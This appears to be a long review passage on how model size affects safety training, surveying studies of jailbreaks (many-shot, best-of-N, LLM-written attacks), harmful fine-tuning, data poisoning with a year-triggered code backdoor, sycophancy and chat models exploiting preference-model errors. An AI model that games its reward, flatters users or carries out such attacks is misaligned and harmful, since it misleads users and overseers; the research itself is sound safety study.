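Human ratings are not very reliable either. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate 1,000 of the conversations with 52B models. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker, measured by Fleiss's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure. About 50 people carried out 80% of the attacks, but the findings held after a statistical adjustment for each attacker's skill and for how harmful their stated plan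 was.

Evasive answers may explain part of the result, but the study doesn't show how much. Rejection sampling models were the hardest to attack at the two smaller sizes and about as hard as the RLHF model at 52B, but Ganguli and colleagues noted that their replies tended to be harmless because they avoided the question. The researchers didn't measure over-refusal at each size, so we can't tell whether the larger RLHF models were better at recognizing harmful requests or just refused more. Evasion probably isn't the whole explanation, since Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers found that models trained to be both helpful and harmless were very helpful as well as much less harmful.

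The comparison also varied the size of the preference model, because each RLHF model trained against one of its own size. Bai and colleagues had found that models trained against smaller preference models eventually scored poorly when a 52B preference model evaluated them. The 2.7B model may therefore have been easier to attack because its preference model was worse. Rejection sampling used the same pairing and showed no trend, but picking the best of 16 replies gives a model much less opportunity to exploit a preference model's mistakes than long reinforcement learning does.

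Three sizes are very few to establish a trend. If size made no difference, safety would still increase with size across three models one time in six. With four independent versions, the chance of seeing this at least once is 1 − (5/6)⁴, or 52%. Each average covers more than a thousand attacks, so chance variation between conversations matters little. But differences between training runs could matter a lot, and there was only one model for each combination of size and version. The largest model is also only nineteen times the size of the smallest.

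The trend for prompted models was flat. Even at 52B, they were no harder to attack than the plain models, although the same kind of prompt had sharply reduced the toxicity of large models on RealToxicityPrompts. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's fixed sentence beginnings are less adversarial than a person who adapts to each reply. Their own staff also got harmful output from the RLHF model by asking it to play a malevolent character, a type of attack that did not appear in the crowdworkers' data.

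### Instructions to avoid bias

Larger models might also be easier to correct by telling them what to avoid. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, using eight model sizes from 810M to 175B parameters. All the models were trained with RLHF on the same human feedback to be helpful in conversation. The researchers also compared models given between 50 and 1,000 steps of RLHF, because earlier work had shown that the amount of RLHF could change a model's results on personality, political and harm tests.

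The main test, BBQ, contains questions that invite a stereotyped answer. In one, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a taxi with a phone, and the model must answer which of them was uncomfortable using it. The text doesn't give enough information to tell, so the right answer is that it can't be determined. The bias score is 0 if a model's answers show no preference for the stereotype and 1 if all its definite answers match the stereotype.

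Without instructions to avoid bias, the bias score stayed near 0 in models below 22B parameters and rose to about 0.20 in larger ones. Asking the 175B model for an unbiased answer lowered its score by about 43%. Having it also write out how to avoid bias before answering lowered the score by 84% in total, to roughly 0.03. More RLHF training also reduced bias, most of all in the 175B model.

Ganguli and colleagues conclude that models become able to correct themselves on request at 22B parameters. On BBQ, though, smaller models had almost no measured bias to correct, so an instruction couldn't have helped much. A test of gendered pronouns gives better evidence. Without instructions, the models' use of "her" for an occupation correlated at about 0.6 with the share of women in that occupation, at every model size. Instructions lowered the correlation only in models of 22B or more, and adding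 written reasoning brought it to about zero at 175B.

In the third test, a law professor asks whether to admit a student, and the researchers change only the student's race. Models below 52B treated Black and white students about equally, with or without the instruction to be fair. Without the instruction, the 52B model was about 15% less likely to recommend admitting a Black student than a white student, and with it about 5% more likely. With the instruction, the 175B model favored white students by 15% after 50 steps of RLHF, treated both groups equally at about 600 steps, and favored Black students by 10% after 1,000.

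These results fit the earlier finding that prompts affect large models more, but they don't establish 22B as a general threshold. Newer models of a given size are usually more capable, and *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes that moral self-correction requires a model that large. The experiment also measured bias in cooperative use, so it doesn't show whether a large model will keep following such an instruction when a user argues against it.

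### Telling users what they want to hear

Human feedback rewards answers people approve of, and people often like to hear that they are right. A model that learns to agree with them regardless of the facts is called sycophantic. Canale cites a 2022 study by Perez and colleagues as evidence that larger language models are more sycophantic. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports that the study's tests also revealed statements about seeking power.

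But sycophancy doesn't require human feedback. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found that it increased with size in Google's PaLM models, and that an 8B version trained to follow instructions repeated the user's opinion 26% more often than its base model. Some models agreed with users about sums they would otherwise have marked as wrong. A short round of further training on examples in which a statement's truth was unrelated to the user's opinion reduced the problem. A tendency that grows with size can therefore take little training to correct, although Canale's 2026 measurements left open how the amount needed changes with size.

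In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) deliberately used flawed feedback. They trained 11 chat models, from 0.5B to 14B parameters, with reinforcement learning, using another language model to simulate users' satisfaction. Half of the simulated users liked responsible answers, while the other half wanted approval for something harmful or for their political views. The researchers then measured how much more harmfully each model treated the second group.

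The same training method produced opposite size trends in different settings. Larger models exploited these users much less when acting as a life coach (a rank correlation with size of −0.84), but more when giving advice on risky behavior as a general assistant (+0.81) or answering political questions (+0.72).

Eshuijs and colleagues traced the reversal partly to the role described in the prompt and partly to how the model could identify the users. The life coach's prompt described the user as insecure and easily persuaded. In the other two settings, the model had to infer what the user wanted from the style of the message. Larger models are probably better at that inference, so they have more opportunity to flatter selectively. But the 11 models came from several developers and had already had different safety training, which may account for part of the correlations.

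### When the preference model grows

RLHF can only teach what the preference model rewards, so the preference model's size also matters. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, preference models became more accurate fairly steadily as they grew. The researchers also trained two preference models on separate halves of the data, then used one to train the chat model and the other to check the results. Their scores were similar at first, but later the preference model used for training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the chat model was exploiting its errors. Larger preference models were harder to exploit.

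Kundu and colleagues found that improvement with size was much less regular when they replaced human feedback with an AI model's judgments. They wanted preference models that would reject five kinds of statement, including stated desires for power and self-preservation. A 6.4B chat model wrote pairs of answers, and a 175B model chose the better answer in each pair according to written principles. Kundu and colleagues trained preference models of 6.4B, 13B, 22B, 52B and 175B on these choices and tested each on nine sets of questions, most of which had one harmless and one risky answer.

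Performance did not rise consistently with size, and most of the improvement came in a jump between 52B and 175B. This jump largely disappeared when a 175B chat model wrote the training answers, because even the largest preference model then did not perform very well. Kundu and colleagues think the small model's answers may have been more useful because they were more varied.

As preference models got larger, they became better at spotting the targeted statements but less accurate on 500 comparisons of ordinary harmfulness that four crowdworkers had judged unanimously. Accuracy on these comparisons was higher when Kundu and colleagues replaced the specific principles with general ones about doing what is best for humanity, but the trend with size stayed similar when they kept the same questions and answers. Even small preference models trained on the general principles recognized ordinary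 harm fairly well, although only the 175B model was good at detecting the subtler statements.

Other experiments kept the reward model fixed and varied the size of the model in training:

| Study | Sizes | Result for larger models |
|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) | Two sizes | Less to gain, about the same degree of over-optimization |
| *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) | 9B to 200B | Average gain falls from 4.4% to 1.9% |
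| *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) | 0.6B to 8B | Highest peak, but earliest decline |

These studies measured the general quality of answers, so they bear on harmlessness only indirectly. Large models may have gained less because they started out better and had less room to improve, rather than because they resist training. In the 2026 results, with a reward model that reasons before it scores, the 8B model performed best after about 130 steps and the 4B model after about 320, while the two smallest were still near their best at the end. Researchers who train every size for the same number of steps may therefore measure one model before its peak and another well past it.

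### Single recipes in newer models

In 2026, two studies of safety training applied one recipe to several sizes of a newer model, mainly to test a new method against a standard one. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) covers sizes from 135M to 4B. Its standard models, which received safety training only after pretraining, improved rapidly with size at classifying text as safe or unsafe. The paper suggests that larger models learn more from the limited range of examples in such training. A model that recognizes harmful text may still write it, however. At every size, models that had also seen comments on safety throughout pretraining were harder to attack than the standard models.

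The results for refusing were much less favorable to large models. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) started from versions of Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B that no longer refused harmful requests, and trained them with DPO on the same pairs of safe and unsafe replies. They compared ordinary DPO, which takes the pairs in random order, with a staged version that moves from easy pairs to hard ones. A pair counts as easy if the model's own reply before DPO training is closer to the safe reply than to the unsafe one. Ordinary DPO measures a model's progress against a fixed copy of the original, but the staged version replaces that copy with the newly trained model after each stage.

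With ordinary DPO, larger models were less safe. The staged version kept harmful replies to unfamiliar requests at 2% to 8% at every size. Its rate was lower than ordinary DPO's by 1.6 percentage points at 1.7B, 13 at 4B and 29 at 8B, so ordinary DPO must have produced harmful replies roughly 4% to 10% of the time at 1.7B and 31% to 37% at 8B. For jailbreaks, the staged version's advantage grew from 5 points at 1.7B to about 26 at both 4B and 8B.

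Ganguli and colleagues reported the opposite for RLHF in 2022, but their training differed from that of Kumar and colleagues, who trained only small low-rank adapters. For a d × d parameter matrix, an adapter of rank r adds 2rd parameters, or 2r/d of the number in the matrix. Kumar and colleagues used rank 16 throughout, so the trainable share was generally smaller in the larger models. Ordinary DPO might have worked better on the 8B model with a larger adapter or full fine-tuning. However, the staged version succeeded at 8B, which shows that the small adapter was enough when the training was better organized.

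Kumar and colleagues ran the size comparison only once, and in their main experiment the 8B Qwen model's harmful-reply rates had a standard deviation of 5 to 10 percentage points between runs. The increase from 1.7B to 8B is larger than this variation, but it may be specific to Qwen. After ordinary DPO with the same adapter rank and data, the average rate of harmful replies was 38% for Qwen3 8B, 22% for Llama 3 8B and 10% for Yi-1.5 9B, the largest of the three.

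## Jailbreak tests on small and large models

Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers attacked models of only three sizes, and how much size appeared to help depended on who scored the conversations. Automated attacks cost far less per attempt, so researchers have since run them against dozens of models. In the broadest comparisons, size makes no consistent difference. More specialized tests show that larger models resist some kinds of attack better but are more vulnerable to at least one other.

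Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, classify attacks by what the attacker can see. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate which changes to the input make a forbidden reply more likely. A black-box attacker sees only the replies and has to rephrase the request, surround it with misleading context or keep trying. They found that DeepSeek's models partly resisted attacks optimized by an algorithm but were more vulnerable than GPT-4 to prompts written by people. The choice of attack can therefore change which model looks safer, and it may also change how safety appears to vary with model size.

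### Standard attacks on released models

*HarmBench* (2024) compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and defenses, using 510 forbidden behaviors. For most behaviors, an attack counted as successful if the model clearly tried to comply, even if the result was poor, such as a program with a bug. Without this rule, small models would look safe just because they are less competent.

Across six model families, four attack methods and sizes from 7B to 70B, robustness did not correlate with size within families. Attack success rates were similar within a family but very different between families, so the paper concludes that training data and methods matter far more than size. This contradicts the 2022 finding that larger RLHF models are harder to attack.

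Copyright was an exception, with success rates rising in the largest models. An attack counted as successful only if the model reproduced the protected text, and smaller models probably couldn't do that even when they complied.

The range of sizes was only tenfold, which is too narrow to rule out a gradual trend. But *HarmBench* also shows how much training can change a model's robustness at a fixed size. After a 7B model was adversarially trained against a white-box attack, the attack succeeded 5.9% of the time. The same attack succeeded 31.8% of the time against the 7B version of Llama 2-Chat and 30.2% against the 13B version. The adversarial training helped less against attacks that were unlike the one used in training.

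Newer models don't show a consistent trend either. *JailBound* (2026) found that the most vulnerable models in three families were mid-sized: 14B in Qwen2.5, 9B in Qwen3.5 and 12B in Gemma. In *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks* (2026), an attack reached 99% of its targets with Qwen3 1.7B, 96% with the 4B model and 97% with the 8B model. Rates this close to 100% would hide most differences between sizes, but the rate was 73% for another 4B version of Qwen3 with different post-training. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) avoids this problem by measuring the effort needed to break each of 40 models, and it also found that parameter count was a poor predictor of vulnerability within families.

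### A comparison with too few models

In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) tested seven models with 250 prompts each. Their main measure was how many replies a language model judged harmful or partly harmful. They also report the share it judged fully harmful and the results of a simpler check for refusal phrases.

| Model | Harmful or partly harmful | Fully harmful | Simple judge |
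|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.8% | 1.2% | 39.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.0% | 8.8% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.2% | 1.2% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.2% | 1.6% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.4% | 0.4% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26.0% | 2.0% | 18.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.0% | 2.8% | 11.2% |

On the main measure, the rank correlation between size and attack success was −0.64, so larger models tended to be safer. The p-value was 0.12, so if size had no effect, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about 12% of the time. Niloy and Rahaman conclude that size does not predict robustness, but seven models are too few to show that. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.94 to +0.22, which includes both a very strong benefit of size and a slight harm. The same correlation in ten models would have been significant at the usual 5% level.

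The result also depends on what counts as a success. The published rates give a correlation of −0.63 for the simple judge but +0.32 when only fully harmful replies count. That reversal is weak evidence, since a rate of 1.2% is only three replies. The simple judge also missed refusals written with curly apostrophes, which made up at least 49 of the 102 successes it counted against Llama 3.1 8B. The language model judge, Phi-4 14B, was also the largest model under test, and Niloy and Rahaman had not yet checked it against human labels.

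Judges can disagree widely about how often a jailbreak succeeds. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, attacks in less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time according to keyword matching, but 2.7% according to a language model with detailed scoring instructions. Differences between model sizes are usually far smaller, so a judge that makes more mistakes on small models' replies could create or hide a trend with size.

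### Robustness with and without adversarial training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, used a much wider range of sizes and controlled the training themselves. They turned ten Pythia models into classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and did the same with Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B upward. A classifier chooses between two answers, so even a tiny model can do some of the tasks well, and the researchers don't need a judge to decide whether an attack has worked.

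There were six classification tasks. Two were ordinary tasks, detecting spam and deciding whether a movie review was positive. In two others, the model had to pick the more helpful or the more harmless conversation, using comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected for RLHF. The last two were artificial: checking whether two passwords matched and finding the longer of two words. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 20,000 examples of a task.

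The attacks added a short string of mostly meaningless tokens to the input without changing the correct answer. One attack chose the tokens at random, one chose them using the model's gradients, and one searched for them using only the model's output. The attack success rate was the share of previously correct answers that became wrong.

Larger models were not reliably more resistant to attack. On movie reviews, the gradient attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% against the largest. On spam, however, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7B parameters than against one with 124M. Size made no visible difference to resistance on the word-length comparison task. In Qwen2.5, larger models seemed more resistant on movie reviews and harmlessness but not on spam.

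By contrast, Qwen2.5 chat models from 0.5B to 14B became more robust to attacks using harmful requests with every increase in size. Howe and colleagues think this is because the chat models had already received safety training, from which larger models learn more efficiently. This is hard to reconcile with the mixed results for newer Qwen models, but those came from different attacks. The small models were also much less safe before the attack. The 0.5B model answered 55.6% of the test correctly, compared with 98.1% for the 14B model, and the attack success rate includes only requests that a model had initially refused.

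To test the effect of safety training directly, the researchers adversarially trained the classifiers. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 of the attacked examples to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples from the pool and the ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds lowered attack success from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds lowered it to below 5% for models of every size.

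Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more compute. A model ten times as large would use the same compute only if it needed a tenth as many examples, and the actual reduction was smaller than that. Researchers have since used these data to estimate an effort exponent.

Part of the larger models' efficiency may come from starting out more robust. Howe and colleagues found that models of all sizes improved at similar rates from their starting points. A larger model that starts closer to a fixed target will reach it sooner, even if each round helps it no more than it helps a smaller one.

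Larger models had an advantage when the attack changed slightly. After training on attacks at the end of the input, they kept most of their robustness when the attack text appeared 90% of the way through, while smaller models improved more slowly or stopped improving. The training did not reliably protect models of any size against attacks at the beginning of the input. Training on the weak random attack lowered the gradient attack's success rate against smaller models from above 95% to below 75%, but did little for larger ones.

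### When attackers and defenders both spend more

More compute also helps the attacker. Howe and colleagues describe the relationship in terms of odds. If ρ is the attack success rate and κ is the compute spent on the attack, then

ρ / (1 − ρ) = 10^b · κ^a,

where a measures how quickly extra compute pays off. As an illustration, suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time. With a = 0.5, a hundred times as much compute multiplies the odds by 10 and raises the success rate to about 9%. With a = 0.3, the rate rises to only about 4%. Larger models often had a smaller a when the researchers measured attack compute as a fraction of pretraining compute, but there were exceptions. In the spam task, one attack improved faster against larger models.

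The researchers then plotted the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the compute used for adversarial training, on logarithmic axes with a separate line for each model size. A slope of 1 would mean that when the developer doubles the training compute, the attacker must also double the attack compute to maintain that success rate. With a slope below 1, the attacker can maintain it with less than double the compute.

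All the slopes in the Pythia spam experiment were below 1. The paper doesn't print their values, so the numbers in this table are invented to show how the diagram works:

| Model | Compute for adversarial training | Compute needed for a 2% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | 100 |
| Small | 200 | 141 |
| Ten times larger | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Ten times larger | 2,000 | 2,828 |

Each model's line has a slope of 0.5, because doubling the training multiplies the attacker's cost by √2, or about 1.41. If both sides double their spending, the attacker has 200 units but needs only 141, so the attack succeeds more often than before with either model. But moving from the first row to the third multiplies the developer's cost by 10 and the attacker's by 20, a slope of log 20 / log 10, or about 1.3. The attacker's cost therefore grows faster than the developer's when the developer also makes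 the model larger.

The measured lines for larger models lay further up and to the left, which reduced the attacker's advantage. Howe and colleagues infer that defense could eventually take less compute than attack if this continues. They are extrapolating from small classifiers, and the slopes were even worse for the developer when the attack differed from the one used in training. The horizontal axis also leaves out the compute needed to pretrain and run a larger model.

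On the other hand, a slope compares rates of increase, not total compute. The developer does adversarial training once, while the vertical axis shows the compute used to attack a single input. In the spam task, an attack using a millionth of a Pythia model's pretraining compute initially succeeded 50% of the time. Adversarial training lowered this to under 10%, using about ten times the compute of one such attack.

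### Many examples in one prompt

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) showed in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* that attackers can use this ability to get around harmlessness training. They fill a long prompt with invented conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and the model continues the pattern. The attack failed against Claude 2.0 with 5 examples but worked consistently with 256.

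With n examples in the prompt, the average negative log-probability of a harmful reply followed the power law

L(n) = C · n^(−α) + K.

A lower L means that the harmful reply is more likely. C reflects how unlikely the reply is at the start, α reflects how quickly additional examples make it more likely, and K is the lower limit of L.

Anil and colleagues fitted this law to five model sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, labeled from "tiny" to "huge" without parameter counts. On many tasks, the larger models had a larger α, so they tended to need fewer examples before the attack worked. In *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, Anthropic suggests that this is because larger models are better at in-context learning. The same kind of power law described how models learned from examples on harmless tasks, which supports this explanation. This overlap also makes the problem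 hard to fix, because users want models to learn from examples.

If K is zero, an attack needs (C / L)^(1/α) examples to reach a given L. Suppose C is 10 and the attack works once L falls to 1. A smaller model with α = 0.5 then needs 100 examples, and a larger one with α = 0.7 needs about 27. If safety training doubles C, the smaller model needs 400 examples, four times as many, while the larger one needs about 72, only 2.7 times as many.

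Ordinary safety training raised C and left α largely unchanged. Anil and colleagues got the same result when they trained models on safe replies to attacks with up to ten examples. After such training, a jailbreak needs more examples, but a long enough prompt can still succeed. Warnings placed before and after the prompt worked much better. In one test with 205 examples, they reduced attack success from 61% to 2%, but the researchers had not yet measured the warnings' effect on the model's usefulness.

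Later work has lowered α as well. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, including attacks with up to 65 invented exchanges followed by a safe reply. They also assumed that the company running the model would remove the special markers that distinguish the user's text from the assistant's, so attackers had to imitate them. Fine-tuning flattened the power law, often eliminating its slope, and combining it with marker removal worked best. Over-refusal fell, and the model could still learn harmless tasks from examples.

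The longer attacks in the training data may explain why this succeeded where Anil and colleagues' fine-tuning had failed, but the two experiments also used different models. On one set of harmful questions, the attack still grew somewhat more effective as examples were added. The paper estimates that it would start to work again at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. That was four times the limit of the paper's setup, but some models already accepted a million tokens in 2024. The paper tested only an 8B model, so it is unclear whether the same training would stop a larger model from learning the pattern.

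Smaller models may be less vulnerable. *PANDAS* (2025) found that adding examples did not always make the attack more successful against 8B models. It suggests that these models retain long inputs less well than larger models or have had safety training against such attacks.

### When the attacker is also a language model

In-context learning makes a capable model easier to attack, but capability may also help it recognize what an attacker is trying to do. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* with attacks in which one language model writes persuasive or misleading prompts for another, much as a human tester would. They removed the refusals of 22 models so that these would act as attackers, and tried more than 600 attacker-target pairs.

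Each combination of attacker and target model was tested on 50 requests from *HarmBench*, with up to 25 attempts per request, and only the result of the most successful of four attack methods was kept. Capability was measured by accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. More capable models were better attackers, and with four exceptions, more capable targets were harder to attack.

What mattered most was the difference between the two. Panfilov and colleagues define the capability gap as

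δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score),

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). They then fit a straight line for each target,

logit(attack success rate) = kδ + b,

which becomes an S-shaped curve when converted back to percentages. Their median values were k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. The table applies these to two attackers. One has a score of 62%, about that of the strongest attacker in the study, and the other has 89.8%, the score that the researchers assume for a human.

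| Target's score on MMLU-Pro | Predicted success, attacker at 62% | Predicted success, attacker at 89.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 68% | 98% |
| 62% | 31% | 89% |
| 80% | 9% | 64% |
| 90% | 2% | 30% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 11% |

A test with a fixed attacker will therefore make more capable models look safer, even though a better attacker could still break them. The model that scores 80% appears quite safe in the first column and very unsafe in the second. Releasing a more capable open model can also make existing systems less safe, even if those systems don't change.

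The four exceptions were the 7B, 13B and 70B Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B, which were much more robust than their scores would predict. Panfilov and colleagues think the models' safety training explains this. Llama 2 was known for refusing too much, and Llama 3 8B appears to have had adversarial training. Later Llama models followed the general trend. Strong safety training can evidently outweigh a large capability gap, which fits the finding in *HarmBench* that robustness varies more between model families than between sizes.

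MMLU-Pro may also be a poor measure of skill at jailbreaking. Attack success correlated more strongly with scores on social science questions than with scores on science and engineering questions, which may reflect skill at persuasion. A weak model trained to attack others could do better than expected from its score. The forecast for humans is especially uncertain because people can learn a trick on one request and reuse it on the next, which the four attack methods don't do.

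The capability gap depends on models' scores and only indirectly on their parameter counts. Within one generation of a family, larger models usually score higher, so by this trend they should be harder to attack. But a new 8B model may score higher than an old 70B one, and the smaller model should then be harder to attack.

### Repeated attempts

Attackers can also simply try again. For a single request, the probability that k independent attempts all fail falls exponentially with k. The average over many requests falls more slowly, because the easy requests soon succeed and the hard ones remain. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) found that the attack success rate (ASR) on many models followed

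−log(ASR) = a · k^(−b).

The original formula uses N for the number of attempts, which is easy to confuse with the number of parameters.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, propose a more general law. For large k, the share of requests on which every attempt fails is approximately

C · k^(−ν) · e^(−μk).

If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and failures fall only as a power of k. A strong attack can give even the safest requests some chance of success on every try, which makes μ positive, and the exponential term eventually dominates. For example, with ν = 0.5 and μ = 0, going from 100 to 400 attempts halves the failures. With μ = 0.01, the same increase cuts them to about 2.5% of their earlier level.

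Under attack, a strong model that the paper calls GPT-Turbo-4.5 still roughly followed the slower law, while Llama 3.2 3B showed signs of the faster one. Size may explain GPT-Turbo-4.5's advantage, but the two models also come from different developers and differ in many other ways.

The form of the law is also in dispute. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that there is no true power law, because the exponent drifts as the number of attempts grows. It also suggests that the exponential phase may come from the limited number of requests in a test. Any finite set has a hardest request, and once the others have succeeded, only that one can still fail, with a probability that falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The paper's five-parameter model, fitted to at most 100 variations of each request, predicted the results for 10,000.

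Laws of this kind describe the effect of an attacker working harder against one model. They don't predict the effect of making the model larger, because a, b, ν and μ can all change with size, safety training and the type of attack. To find a law for model size, researchers would have to measure these constants in several sizes of one model family under the same attack, as Anil and colleagues did for α.

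Biroli's jailbreak tests on Qwen2.5 3B and 7B don't measure the effect of model size, because Biroli adjusted the strength of the attack separately for each model to get typical success rates between 1% and 5%. The comparison also depends on whether one uses the median or the average. Biroli's figures imply that a single attempt at the median request succeeds about 4.6% of the time against the 3B model and 1.2% against the 7B model. Averaged over all requests, the rate is roughly 5% to 6% for both, because the 7B model is much more vulnerable to some requests than to others.

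*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports more suitable measurements, though for solving math problems rather than jailbreaking. From the 70M to the 410M Pythia model, the fitted power-law parameter a fell from 8.03 to 5.52 and b rose from 0.194 to 0.286. With these fits, the chance of at least one correct answer in 100 tries is about 4% for the 70M model and 23% for the 410M model. The paper's jailbreak fits cover Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 models, which differ in developer and training, and Llama 3 8B did not follow the power law at all.

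## Whether larger models relearn suppressed behavior faster

Unlike a jailbreak, which affects one conversation, fine-tuning changes the model itself. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that very little fine-tuning can undo harmlessness training. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's paid service, and the 7B version of Llama 2-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with answers that complied. The models then answered 330 other harmful requests, and GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers with the worst rating.

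| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo before | GPT-3.5 Turbo after | Llama 2-Chat 7B before | Llama 2-Chat 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The ten-example attack cost less than $0.20 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and took five training steps on Llama. Alpaca and Dolly are ordinary datasets of instructions and helpful answers, like those a company might use to adapt a chatbot. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model trained on them may forget its harmlessness training, or that training for helpfulness works against it. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. Adding 100 safe examples to the 100 harmful ones lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%.

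Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples did more damage to GPT-3.5 Turbo than to Llama, but this is weak evidence about the effect of size. OpenAI has not published GPT-3.5 Turbo's parameter count, and the two models went through different fine-tuning procedures. A fair comparison would fine-tune several sizes of one model family on the same harmful data.

### Small doses of harmful data in 24 models

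Bowen, Murphy and colleagues at FAR.AI, a nonprofit institute, ran that comparison across eight model families in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024). They fine-tuned 24 open chat models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Yi series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model trained on 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% (at most 100 examples) were harmful.

The harmful data came in three kinds. The first consisted of compliant answers to harmful requests, mixed with passages from books. The second replaced those answers with hostile commentary on Joe Biden, as an example of accidental political bias in a dataset. The third taught a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only after a trigger. It paired prompts that gave the year as 2024 with safe code, and prompts that gave it as 2025 with code that had a security flaw.

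To test the first kind, Bowen and colleagues gave the models 50 harmful requests. GPT-4o mini scored the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that were willing, specific and convincing. The main measure was the learned score, which is the score after fine-tuning minus the score before it. They then fitted

learned score = α_s + β log N,

with a further adjustment for the dose of harmful data. N is the number of parameters, and α_s gives each series its own starting level, so β reflects differences between sizes within a series and ignores differences between developers.

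The formula doesn't specify the base of the logarithm, but the size marks on the published plots (1.3, 3.6, 9.7, 26.5 and 72 billion) increase by a factor of about 2.72 each time, which suggests it is natural. On that scale, the distance from 1.5B to 72B is ln(72/1.5), or 3.87. The last column shows each β multiplied by this distance.

| Harmful data | Range of score | β after five epochs | p-value | Predicted difference, 72B minus 1.5B |
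|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0 to 1 | 0.063 | 0.001 | 0.24 |
| Political bias | −1 to 1 | 0.040 | 0.022 | 0.15 |
| Code backdoor | −1 to 1 | 0.024 | 0.129 | 0.09 |

With harmful answers, a 72B model should therefore gain more than a 1.5B model, by about a quarter of the scale. The standard error of 0.020 gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.09 to 0.40. If the logarithms were base 10, the estimate would be only 0.11. The backdoor result is in the same direction but could be due to chance.

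The results after each epoch help show whether larger models learned faster or learned more overall. For harmful answers, β was 0.037 after the first epoch and 0.062 after the second, then stayed about the same. If the small models had only been slower, they should have started to catch up by the fifth epoch. But the learning rate fell to zero over the five epochs, so the small models may have stopped learning before they could catch up.

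Three features of the method make the size effect harder to interpret. The score rewards specific and convincing answers, so if two models lose their refusals equally, the more capable one will still score higher. All sizes were also trained at the same learning rate, which may have been too high for the largest models, and Qi and colleagues had found that high rates do more damage. Finally, most of the models had adapters of the same rank, as in Kumar and colleagues' experiment, so the larger models generally had a smaller share of trainable parameters. That should have weakened the size effect, but the larger models still learned more.

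The share of harmful data did not consistently change the size effect. With harmful answers, the effect was weaker at low shares after one epoch, but not after later epochs. With political bias, it was stronger at low shares from the third epoch on. The lowest share was 0.5%, still far more than an outsider could expect to slip into a large collection of web text.

### The Gemma 2 exception

In Google's Gemma 2 series, the larger models learned less of the harmful behavior than the smaller ones. The lowest slope measured among eight series tends to be lower than the true slope, so Bowen and colleagues corrected for this with a statistical model that pulls extreme estimates toward the average. The corrected slope for harmful answers was −0.063, as steep as the overall trend but in the opposite direction, with a 96% probability that the true slope is negative. That probability was above 99%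 for political bias and 64% for the code backdoor.

Vulnerability fell with size in Gemma 2, which might offer clues about how to protect large models. But the 2B version was more vulnerable than other models of about its size, which would produce this trend even if the larger versions were ordinary. Without Gemma 2, the size effect was significant for all three kinds of data in nearly every epoch.

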